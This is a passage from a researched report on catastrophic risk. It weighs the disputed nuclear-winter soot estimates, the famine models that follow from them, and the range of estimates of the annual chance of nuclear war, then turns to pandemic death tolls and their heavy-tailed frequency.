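The main challenge to the 5 Tg figure came in 2018 from Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They modelled the same war between India and Pakistan, with 100 explosions, but simulated the fire and its plume instead of assuming, as earlier studies had, that the smoke would rise high. They then passed the smoke to a climate model. In their most intense case the fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, but only about 0.8 Tg entered the stratosphere at first, and the cooling was much weaker than in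 the 5 Tg studies.

They had also generously assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel turned into soot, which is equivalent to about fifty times the rate that Toon and colleagues used. The National Academies committee concludes that with rates measured in real fires, the effect on the global climate would have been negligible.

In a 2019 reply, Robock and his co-authors argued that the simulated area, modelled on an American suburb, held too little fuel to represent crowded cities in India or Pakistan, and that the fire simulation was too short. They also complained that outsiders could not easily get the data and code to check the results. Reisner and colleagues answered that Robock's group had made overly pessimistic assumptions.

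The two sides assume very different amounts of fuel. If nearly all the burned carbon became soot, the 100 fires in the Los Alamos study burned less than 10 million tonnes of fuel, whereas the 5 Tg case needs about 300 million tonnes. A simulation of sparse suburbs cannot rule out nuclear winter after attacks on dense cities. Simulations that start with 5 Tg of soot in the upper atmosphere do not test whether a war would put it there.

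Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that the amount of cooling depended on the fire. They simulated single smoke plumes while varying the fuel, wind and moisture, then put the smoke into a global climate model. Weak fires sent smoke only 2 to 4 km up and had almost no effect on the climate. Stronger fires put more smoke into the upper troposphere and caused more cooling.

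Whether a nuclear war would cause nuclear winter depends on what burns, and this conditional answer fits the evidence better than a flat yes or no. Hess reviewed the opposing views on soot in 2021. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, still describes estimates ranging from "impossible" to "guaranteed", because researchers have not established how well modern cities would burn.

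### What could narrow the range

The National Academies committee judged knowledge of the climate system "relatively robust" and knowledge of fires and their emissions much poorer. Each step in the chain adds uncertainty, so the range of possible outcomes is widest at the end. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the smoke from any of the four sizes of war it considered. The largest, with 2,000 explosions mostly outside cities, could produce far less soot than the 150 Tg case, but nobody yet knows how much less.

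The committee mainly recommends that several groups run the same cases through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. It also calls for better maps of the flammable material in cities, measurements of the smoke from urban fires, and war scenarios with a realistic mix of targets. Better fire data would probably help most, because a climate model cannot correct a soot estimate that is seventy times too high or too low.

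Robock and colleagues, on the Rutgers side of the debate, agree that a key unknown is how fuels would burn and fires behave after an attack, although they think current models probably underestimate the full human damage. They also report that the main US federal agencies do not fund this research.

A United Nations panel is conducting the organisation's first study in 35 years of the effects of nuclear war. The General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up the panel, which is due to report in 2027. The study covers climate, radiation, public health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy.

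## Food supply and famine after a nuclear war

Hunger could kill far more people than the explosions, most of them in countries that no warhead had hit. Crops need warmth, light and water, and smoke in the stratosphere would reduce all three. Cereals need a certain total amount of warmth to ripen, so they ripen late in a cold summer, and if frost comes first, the farmer harvests little or nothing. A few degrees of cooling could therefore end maize growing near its northern limit, though it could help wheat in countries that are now too hot for it. Dimmer light would also slow growth, and weaker monsoons would leave less water for rain-fed fields.

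Livestock would decline along with the crops. About half of what farm animals eat comes from cropland, and the cold would stunt the pasture that supplies the rest. Fisheries would suffer less, because the sea cools slowly, but wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's food calories. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) summarises simulations in which heavier fishing after a war raised the catch slightly, until overfishing caused it to plunge.

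Stored grain could cover much of the first year's loss. After that, a country that could not feed itself would depend on imports, and exporters might by then be keeping their food at home.

### Xia and colleagues' six wars

The most widely quoted famine figures come from a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues. They fed temperature, rainfall and sunlight from a climate model into a crop model for maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and into a model of sea fisheries. They assumed that all other crops would shrink in proportion to these four. They then calculated the food available in each country in the second year after the war, when people would already have eaten the stored food.

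With 5 Tg of soot, calories from the four crops fell by an average of 7% over the first five years, a larger drop than in any year since records began in 1961. The loss reached 50% with 47 Tg and about 90% with 150 Tg. The severity of the famine also depends on how people respond, so Xia and colleagues tested several responses. The table shows the case in which people eat half of the grain now fed to animals and all international food trade stops.

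| Soot | Warheads on cities | Direct deaths | Change in world food calories, second year | People left without food | Share of the 6.7 billion studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | +14% | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | −6% | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | −17% | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | −28% | 2.1 billion | 31% |
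| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | −37% | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | −77% | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The headline estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan comes from the 37 and 47 Tg rows. Both assume 100-kiloton warheads, more than twice as powerful as anything either country had tested. The 47 Tg case also uses 500 of them, although the two countries have only about 360 warheads between them. With 250 Hiroshima-sized weapons, the number without food is under 1 billion. All the rows also depend on disputed estimates of how much soot from burning cities would reach the stratosphere.

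Losses would differ widely between countries. In the 37 Tg case, Russia's food supply drops by 88% and China's by 75%, but India's drops by only 5% and Pakistan's by 12%. These figures cover the change in climate alone, not the destruction in the countries at war. With 150 Tg, the United States, Russia and China each lose about 99% of their food. Australia could still feed its people, because its wheat harvest would hold up and it normally exports much of what it grows.

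### How a shortage becomes a number of deaths

Xia and colleagues assumed that each country would give part of its population 1,911 kcal a day, enough for an underweight person to keep doing normal physical work. They assumed that everyone else would get no food and would starve.

They did not divide the food equally because equal shares can be too small to keep anyone alive. Suppose a country has 500 kcal a day for each person, and survival takes 1,900. If everyone gets an equal share, everyone eventually starves. If the country gives 1,900 kcal a day each to as many people as it can, the food supports 500 ÷ 1,900, or about 26% of the population.

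Concentrating a fixed amount of food in this way keeps the most people alive. Governments would find this hard, and Robock and colleagues expect that people denied food would attack those who had it, so the real toll could be higher. It could also be lower, because some people could survive on less than 1,911 kcal a day by moving very little.

In the 150 Tg case, the world would have somewhat more than 500 kcal per person per day, enough to support over a quarter of humanity if the food could be sent anywhere. Xia and colleagues estimate that only a fifth would survive, because they assume that spare food in one country cannot reach another.

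The end of trade matters even more in the smaller wars. With 5 Tg of soot, the world has more food for people than before, because the grain no longer fed to animals outweighs the lost harvest, yet 255 million people go without food. Xia and colleagues calculated that if trade stopped without a war, about 5% of people, some 350 million, could not be fed from their own country's harvest. So the 5 Tg famine comes from the loss of trade, not from a world shortage. Even with 47 Tg, there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the animals' grain, wasted nothing and shared the food equally across the world, but these measures could not feed everyone after 150 Tg.

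More recently, Robock and colleagues estimated about 6 billion deaths after a US–Russian war. Their assumptions are nearly the same as those of the 2022 study: no trade, no stored food left, no waste, half the livestock eaten in the first year, and the remaining food given to part of each population at the minimum intake. With no household waste, the 2022 study estimated 5.1 billion deaths, or 76% of the 6.7 billion people it covered. The same share of today's population would be about 6.3 billion, so the higher estimate probably reflects a larger population rather than a worse harvest.

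Adding any of these famine figures to the direct deaths would count some people twice, because Xia and colleagues did not remove the people killed by the explosions before dividing up the food.

### Other estimates of the lost harvest

Jägermeyr and colleagues (2020), in *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security*, ran six crop models for the 5 Tg case and found that calories from the four main crops fell by about 13%, nearly twice the loss that Xia and colleagues found. Stocks and trade could largely absorb this in the first year, but less so as the losses continued. By the fifth year, Jägermeyr and colleagues expected the supply of maize and wheat to be 13% lower worldwide and more than 20% lower in 71 countries with 1.3 billion people. Many of the people facing these shortages would survive.

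Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, studied maize across the same range of wars as Xia and colleagues. They found that annual production would fall by 7% with 5 Tg of soot and by 80% with 150 Tg, and would take 7 to 12 years to recover. They also estimated that damage from ultraviolet light, which earlier harvest studies had left out, could reduce production by a further 7%. A Penn State University news release, *Simulating the unthinkable* (Mulhollem), adds this to the 80% loss to give a worst case of 87%. But the ultraviolet damage would peak six to eight years after the war, when the worst of the cold should have passed, so the two losses would probably not peak in the same year.

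Farmers could plant maize that ripens faster and tolerates cooler weather. Shi and colleagues calculated that this would raise production over the recovery period by 10% compared with no adaptation. A harvest that would otherwise be 20% of normal would instead be 22%. Farmers might not find enough of the right seed, so the researchers propose storing regional seed kits in advance.

These studies are less independent than they look, because Xia also co-authored the maize study and Jägermeyr and colleagues' paper. Xia and colleagues ran each case above 5 Tg only once, with one climate model and one crop model. Crop models were built for present or warmer climates, and nobody can test them against a sudden cooling of 10 °C.

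The estimates are probably too low in some respects because they leave out, for example, killing frosts and the loss of pollinating insects. The effect of other gaps, such as the omission of winter wheat, is unclear. Xia and colleagues modelled spring wheat and thought winter wheat might do worse, since it grows through the coldest months. But in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025), Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues think farmers could switch to winter wheat because it withstands frost better.

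### Lost fertiliser and broken trade

A war could also cut harvests by stopping the production of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) modelled a worldwide halt in their production, with no change in climate. Farmers would use up the remaining stocks within the first year. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* estimates that such a breakdown could reduce staple crop harvests by up to 40%. Countries with the most intensive farming, including many of the main exporters, would lose most. Russia would lose less because its farmers use less fertiliser.

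Jehn and colleagues used these results, and Xia and colleagues' harvest figures, to work out how trade in each crop would change. Their model reduces each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest. With 37 Tg of soot, most countries would lose more than half of their imports of the main crops. Canada, Russia and the United States would have little wheat to sell, and Australia would be the last major exporter. If Australia also stopped exporting, the world wheat trade would practically end. Rice trade would hold up better, with typical losses of 30 to 50%, because India, the largest exporter, would stay fairly warm.

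Losing fertiliser and fuel would reduce the typical country's wheat harvest by about as much as the cooling would, but it would disrupt trade less because the damage would be spread more evenly across countries. Most countries would lose 20 to 30% of their wheat imports. If a war caused both the cooling and the industrial breakdown, many countries would lose 70 to 100% of their food imports. The combined loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses, because a field that is too cold for wheat cannot lose much more from a lack of fertiliser.

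These results are best read as a minimum, because the model leaves out governments' decisions to keep food for their own people. Jehn and colleagues expect that many countries would ban exports. Suppose a country grows 100 million tonnes of grain, eats 70 million and exports 30 million, and then loses 30% of its harvest. In the model it still exports 21 million tonnes, but a government that fed its own people first would export nothing.

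### How much of the famine could be prevented

Resilient foods are those that people could still produce at scale with little sunlight or industry. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, calculated how much these foods, rationing and continued trade could together reduce the famine after a nuclear war that put 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere. They measured this by the share of people who could get 2,100 kcal a day in the worst month of the following years.

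| Measures | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | not reported |
| Less waste; feed and biofuel crops diverted to people | 29% | 52% |
| Also rationed stocks, and people fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Also resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

The worst case, 15%, is close to the 19% that Xia and colleagues found under similar assumptions, but the two estimates are not independent, because Rivers and colleagues took the crop losses from that study. The best case, 109%, would mean enough food for everyone. Without trade, even complete adaptation in every country would leave nearly a third of people unfed, or about 2.7 billion of today's population, though it would still feed more than four times as many people as doing nothing.

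Rivers and colleagues included five kinds of resilient food. Farmers would move potatoes, sugar beet and other hardy crops to the tropics, build simple greenhouses and grow seaweed. Factories would make sugar from wood fibre and protein from bacteria fed on natural gas. Without trade, each adds only 2 to 6 percentage points, so none would be enough on its own.

Seaweed farms would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times the rate at which the world's factories made it in 2016. The plan also includes 190 million hectares of greenhouses, an area nearly the size of Mexico. For the hardy crops, Rivers and colleagues used a formula that raises the harvest in the coldest year from 11% to 17% of normal, a gain of more than half. Shi and colleagues found a gain of only 10% from better-adapted maize. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because the first study changes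 the crop and the second changes only the variety, but the larger gain is an assumption that no one has tested in cold, dim tropical conditions.

The hardy crops would take about ten months to make a difference. In the model, Nigeria has small stocks and a late harvest, so it runs short in the first six months, before most of the new food arrives.

Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Expansion of Cropland Area During an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenario*, estimated that clearing shrubland and young forest could also supply between 9% and 34% of the world's calorie needs within the first year. The range is wide because it covers different assumptions about how much land people could clear. A review by García Martínez and colleagues (2025), *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, stresses the importance of increasing production quickly and continuing trade. Much of this research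 comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes preparation for such events, and it would benefit from independent checks.

### Would trade continue?

Rivers and colleagues think most trade would probably stop unless governments had agreed beforehand to keep it going. They base this on past behaviour. Several countries banned food exports in 2007–08, when rice prices rose, in early 2020, when COVID-19 spread, and in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. World harvests had barely fallen in any of these crises, and in the past hundred years global production has never fallen more than a few percent below expectations. Governments that ban exports when prices rise would probably also ban them if most of the harvest failed.

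But none of these crises stopped world trade in food. In 2008, only a quarter of the 77 governments in a United Nations survey acted to increase their food supply, according to *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2024). Such measures can pass the shortage on to other countries. After a small war that cut harvests by 7 to 13%, partial restrictions and high prices therefore seem more likely than the total halt in trade that Xia and colleagues assume. The danger would then be greatest for people in poor importing countries, who might be unable to pay for food.

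Surplus food would also give some governments a reason to trade. Australia and Argentina could grow more than they eat, and countries with long coastlines could produce more seaweed than their people could tolerate eating. They might send food early in exchange for fuel, fertiliser or later deliveries. Britain in the Second World War is a partial precedent. Blockades cut off much of its trade, farmers switched from livestock to staple crops, and rationing gave the poorest people a better diet than before the war. The precedent is only partial because Britain continued to import meat and the weather was normal.

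The 150 Tg case is much harder. Trade would need ships, fuel, open ports and a working payment system, and Rivers and colleagues assume these survive. Robock and colleagues point out that sea ice could block ports that are now ice-free, including some on the Yellow Sea. Few countries would have anything to export, and an export ban by one or two of them could lead others to do the same. Feeding everyone would require trade to continue and every major adaptation to succeed within about a year, which looks very unlikely without preparation. Feeding many more than 15% of people looks achievable, because countries could divert animal feed to people and ration grain without new technology or foreign partners.

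Preparation would cost little compared with the harm a famine would do. Rivers and colleagues estimate that research and pilot plants for resilient foods would cost between $30 million and $300 million. However, Shi considers internationally coordinated planning unlikely, even for seed kits.

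## How likely a nuclear war is

The risk of a famine that could kill billions depends on how likely the nuclear war that would cause it is, and nobody can measure that directly. Researchers have estimated it by counting the years without a nuclear war, by breaking the path to war into steps and estimating the chance of each, and by asking experts and practised forecasters. The estimates run from about 0.05% to about 2% a year. They differ partly because they cover different events, from a single attack to a full exchange between the United States and Russia.

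### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Those 81 years are stronger evidence against a high annual rate of nuclear use than against a low one. Statisticians commonly reject a rate that would make the actual record less than 5% likely. At 3.6% a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use is 0.964^81, or about 5%, so 3.6% is the highest rate this test allows. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) applies the same method to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and reports an upper limit of 8% a year.

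A rate of 3.6% a year would mean an even chance of nuclear war by 2045. The record doesn't rule out any lower rate, and the upper limit will fall only slowly. It would take about 300 years without a nuclear war to bring the limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%.

The risk also varied over time. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* starts the count in 1955, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, and this later start raises the limit to about 4%. Hellman also thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk between 1955 and 2021, though it made up about 0.1% of the time.

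### Breaking the path to war into steps

Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened if some of the steps leading to it have happened. Hellman's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash before July 2000. By then its tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as other airliners' tyres, and more than 10% of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash began with a burst tyre and a ruptured tank.

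Hellman estimates the risk of nuclear war only to the nearest order of magnitude, at roughly 1% a year, meaning anything from a third of a percent to 3%. A risk of 10% a year is too high, because the chance of surviving 66 years of it would be about 1 in 1,000. Hellman considers 0.1% too low, because it implies that the world could expect to last about a thousand years before a war became likely. At the past rate of one major crisis in 66 years, that period would contain about fifteen crises like the one in 1962, and Hellman doubts that all of them would end peacefully.

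The argument against 0.1% depends on how dangerous the 1962 crisis was, and the people who managed it disagreed widely. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. If such a crisis happens once every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a risk of 0.5% to 0.8% a year, which fits Hellman's range. Bundy's imply 0.015% a year, and even fifteen crises at his odds would have only a 14% chance of producing a war. Smaller crises would raise either figure, but Hellman has not yet estimated by how much.

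Barrett and colleagues modelled one route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires back. Between 1977 and 1983 the American warning system produced 43 to 255 first-stage alerts a year. In three of those seven years, two alerts reached a second stage, which normally requires a signal from another type of sensor. A third stage would bring in the president, and no American alert is known to have reached it. The model multiplies the rate of alerts by the chance that each one moves up a stage and by the chance that leaders then launch. It does this separately for calm periods and crises, when a single type of sensor might be enough.

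Across 10,000 runs with inputs drawn from wide ranges, the median probability was 0.9% a year and the mean 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times lowers the median to 0.3%.

The weakest input is the chance that a leader who considers launching on a false alarm would do it. No leader has ever launched on one, so Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. They then adjusted for the only alarm they knew of that had led a leader to consider launching, which ended peacefully. This gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader in that position would launch, which is probably far too high. They accept that some of their inputs are overestimates, but point out that the model also omits many other ways for a war to start. The alarm rates are more than forty years old, because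 the American military stopped publishing them in the 1980s.

Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk of nuclear war before Russia invaded Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that is a rise from about 1% to 17% a year. At 17% a year, the chance of four years without nuclear war is 48%, so the fact that none has happened since does not refute the claim, but no other estimate is nearly as high.

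### Close calls, and whether they show luck

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, list 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. The best known took place on 27 October 1962, when American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine near Cuba to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a crew member, the captain thought a world war might have begun and ordered the torpedo armed, but others on board dissuaded him.

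On the same day, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried only nuclear air-to-air missiles. A Soviet missile shot down another American spy plane over Cuba. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack the launch site if that happened, but Kennedy decided not to. Most of the group had at first favoured invading Cuba, without knowing that the Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons.

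In September 1983 Soviet satellites wrongly indicated that American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors. Barrett and colleagues class the incident as a second-stage alarm that went no further. In 1995 Russian warning systems picked up a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine. This alarm did reach Russia's leaders, who decided not to respond.

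The debate over such close calls is part of a wider one between nuclear optimists and pessimists, which Lundgren describes in *What Are the Odds?* (2013). Optimists see a close call that ends peacefully as evidence that safeguards work. The alarms of 1983 and 1995 fit this reading fairly well, since a person checked the signal before anyone fired. Pessimists would reply that the outcome depended on who was on duty and on the politics of the time. Russia and the United States were on good terms in 1995, and the rocket that caused that year's alarm might have looked much more threatening in October 1962.

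The events of 1962 are better evidence that luck played a part, because in several of them no safeguard designed for the purpose was in place. Washington could not guard against torpedoes it did not know about, and once the fighters had taken off, little except the pilots' discipline controlled their missiles. Even so, Hellman's estimate of about a 25% chance that the submarine would use its torpedo is based on little more than the fact that one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. Also, a nuclear explosion at sea might not have led to attacks on cities.

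The number of incidents limits how dangerous they could have been on average. If each of the 60 had carried a 5% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been under 5%. At 1% each, it would have been 55%. No more than a few could have been as dangerous as Kennedy thought the 1962 crisis was. Bennett, a contributor to the same volume as Hellman, argues that known close calls can help set a lower bound on past risk, since there were presumably others, but can't be used to calculate it precisely.

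### What experts and forecasters expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists on the risk of nuclear war. The researchers asked 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts) for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, the centenary of Hiroshima. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires. A separate group of 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

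| Group | Median chance by 2045 | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% |

Respondents who gave high estimates cited conflict between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. Those who gave low estimates cited deterrence and the long record of non-use, and some thought that killing 10 million people would require an attack on major cities, which they considered unlikely. Respondents rated conflict between Russia and NATO as the most likely source of a catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across this and conflicts involving China and the United States, the Korean peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran.

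It is hard to say which group to trust more. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were settled within one to six months, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to forecasts twenty years ahead. Experts know the subject better, but people who fear nuclear war may be more likely to make a career of studying it.

A newer exercise suggests that disagreement between individuals matters more than the gap between the groups. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 experts and forecasters attended workshops on imagined crises in 2029, each with 25 people already killed. They estimated the chance of each further step, up to a nuclear strike on an American state. In one crisis with China, their estimates for that strike differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Their field of expertise was unrelated to how likely they thought escalation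 was.

Earlier surveys have a mixed record. Williams and colleagues report that in 2005 the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and no attack came. Most of the experts were thinking of an attack by terrorists. The table gives the main estimates as annual probabilities.

| Source | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Record since 1945 | Any nuclear war | Probably below 3.6% |
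| Hellman | Major nuclear war | About 1% (0.3–3%) |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% (0.02–7%) |
| Security experts, 2005 | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 2.2% |
| Experts, 2024 (Williams and colleagues) | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 (Williams and colleagues) | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

Hellman's figure is four times that of the 2024 experts and twenty times that of the superforecasters, even though a "major" war would be at least as large as the war both groups were asked about. For catastrophic wars, the forecasts look more credible than the step models, whose highest estimates depend on guesses about steps that nobody has taken. But opinions vary so widely that a chance of 1% a year is not absurd.

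The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that relative risks may help decision-makers more than absolute ones, so estimates like these may be more useful for comparing policies than for judging how likely a nuclear war is. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert thought that a secure crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, and the median superforecaster thought 15%.

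### Any use and a large exchange

Most of the nuclear wars that forecasters consider plausible would be small. Participants in the Carnegie workshops generally thought that the most likely first use was a test or demonstration, which might kill nobody. In about two thirds of cases, by their estimates, a war that stopped after the adversary's first use was more likely than one in which the United States also used nuclear weapons, and a strike on an American state was least likely.

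The survey by Williams and colleagues supports this. The median expert saw a 1% chance that a country would deliberately explode a nuclear weapon, other than in a test, before 2030. If that happened, the median expert would multiply the forecast of catastrophe by four, which would take 5% to roughly 20%. Superforecasters would multiply theirs by almost seven, from 1% to about 7%. Both groups therefore think a deliberate explosion would greatly raise the danger, but that the world would still probably avoid 10 million deaths.

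The 2022 forecasting report *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a Russian nuclear test that year at about 7% and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 0.35%, a twentieth as much. A headline about "the risk of nuclear use" could refer to either event.

Even the 10-million-death threshold covers wars of very different sizes, from Xia and colleagues' smallest war between India and Pakistan, with 100 explosions and 27 million direct deaths, to a war with thousands of explosions that starved billions. The forecasts of 1% and 5% by 2045 are therefore upper limits on the chance those respondents would give to a war on the largest scale.

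### What has changed recently

The 2024 survey predates several setbacks. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, though SIPRI reports that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and fighting continued in Ukraine. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

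Russia is building a base in Belarus for its Oreshnik missile, which can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Russia has fired the conventional version at Ukraine, so a defender who saw one coming could not be sure which kind of warhead it carried. Britain plans to buy 12 aircraft that can drop American nuclear bombs. France has ordered an increase in its number of warheads and will stop publishing the total. SIPRI also warns that governments are losing diplomatic channels for managing a crisis. The European Leadership Network's joint statement *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026) adds a concern about the use of artificial intelligence in attack warning systems.

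It is unclear how much these changes have raised the annual chance of nuclear war. In 2023 the National Academies could not tell whether the risk was rising or falling, though they thought the uncertainty had grown. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 can be read in two ways, because nuclear weapons did not prevent it but it stopped before anyone used them. In the 2024 survey, the median expert thought that a conflict between the two countries with more than 500 deaths would raise the risk of catastrophe by about 40%, while the median superforecaster thought it would not change the risk.

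### The Doomsday Clock

In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been. A board of specialists sets the clock each year in consultation with sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

The Doomsday Clock symbolises the judgement of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board on whether the world is dealing with its dangers. Its setting has no unit or time period, and no formula converts the seconds into a probability of war. The setting also reflects climate change, artificial intelligence and disinformation, as UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) explains, so the hands could move without any change in the nuclear risk. The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight during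 the Cuban missile crisis because the Bulletin had not reset it since 1960.

Opinion polls can be misread in a similar way. Semafor's *Fears of global war grow among security experts* (2025) reports that 40% of the experts in an Atlantic Council survey expected a world war within ten years. That figure is the share of experts who expected a war, not the probability they gave it. If each of them had put the chance at 60%, and each of the others had put it at 5%, the average forecast would have been 27%.

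## Natural pandemics and the record of how many they kill

Pandemics, unlike nuclear wars, have happened many times, so researchers can estimate their likelihood partly by counting past ones, but records of how many people they killed are poor. Our World in Data, a statistics website, warns that confirmed deaths can fall far below the true toll, because historical records are incomplete and many countries still do not register causes of death. For recent pandemics, researchers prefer to use excess deaths, which are deaths above the number predicted from earlier trends.

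| Epidemic | Estimated deaths | Share of people alive |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 40–50 million in Europe alone | 10% or more |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 25–100 million | 1.4–5.5% |
| Influenza, 1957 and 1968 | 1–4 million each | 0.03–0.14% |
| HIV, since 1981 | about 44 million | 0.5% |
| COVID-19, 2020–2023 | about 22 million | 0.3% |

The Black Death killed around half of Europe's people within seven years, according to Dattani. The table uses assumed populations of 80 to 100 million for Europe and about 400 million for the world. Including deaths in Asia and Africa would raise the share of the world's population killed, but nobody has a reliable figure for them.

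The death toll of the 1918 pandemic is uncertain by a factor of four, and better data have sometimes raised the estimates. Estimates from vital records put influenza deaths in Japan at 257,000 to 481,000. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) used population counts for each prefecture instead and found a loss of about 2 million people, or 3.7% of the population. The death rate also varied widely from place to place. *The 1918 influenza pandemic in Montevideo* gives 0.11% for that city in 1918 and 0.16% in 1919, compared with 4 to 5.8% for Kenya and up to 8% for one Indian province. Part of this gap is due to method, since the Montevideo figures cover only respiratory deaths.

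HIV has killed about as many people as the 1918 influenza did by many estimates, but over more than forty years. It still killed roughly 630,000 people in 2024, according to UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV.

The newest global estimate for COVID-19, in the World Health Organization (WHO) report *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), is 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, against 7.0 million reported. Excess deaths include people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed, as well as those the virus killed directly. Estimates for 2020 and 2021 differ by more than their stated margins of error. UN News' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19* reports an earlier WHO range of 13.3 to 16.6 million, while *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* gives 17.1 to 19.6 million. Phelan's *Roughly Half the World's Governments Underestimated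 Covid Deaths by the Millions* (2026) describes work by two economists, Shayo and Karlinsky, who found 12.5 million deaths in 134 countries that had reported only 5.1 million.

### A heavy tail

Epidemic death tolls are a clear example of a heavy-tailed, or fat-tailed, distribution. Most outbreaks kill few people, but a handful kill tens of millions and account for much of the total harm.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, measured this on 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and drugs cut many later epidemics short. They defined an epidemic's intensity as the share of humanity it killed per year. For the 1918 influenza they used 32 million deaths over three years, an intensity of 0.57% a year. Among the more severe epidemics, the chance of exceeding a given intensity i followed a power law:

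chance of exceeding i ∝ i^(−0.71)

Doubling the intensity therefore cuts the chance by only about 40%, and multiplying it by ten still leaves a fifth of the original chance. When the exponent is between 0 and −1, the theoretical average is infinite. The world's population limits real deaths, but one more large epidemic can still sharply raise the average from any actual record.

### The chance of another 1918

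The yearly chance of a very severe epidemic is roughly the number of new epidemics per year multiplied by the chance that any one of them is that severe. Marani and colleagues estimate that about 1 epidemic in 285 reaches the intensity of the 1918 flu. Around 1918 there were about three new epidemics a year, so the yearly chance of one that intense was 1.1%. In 2000–2019 there were fewer than one a year, and the chance was 0.25%, or once in 400 years on average, which is 22% over a century. If new diseases emerged three times as often, as Marani and colleagues think possible within decades, the average interval would fall to 127 years and the chance per century would rise to 55%.

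They calculated that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 should occur every 59 years, but that interval is too short because they used reported deaths. With WHO's estimate of excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, the same power law gives roughly a century.

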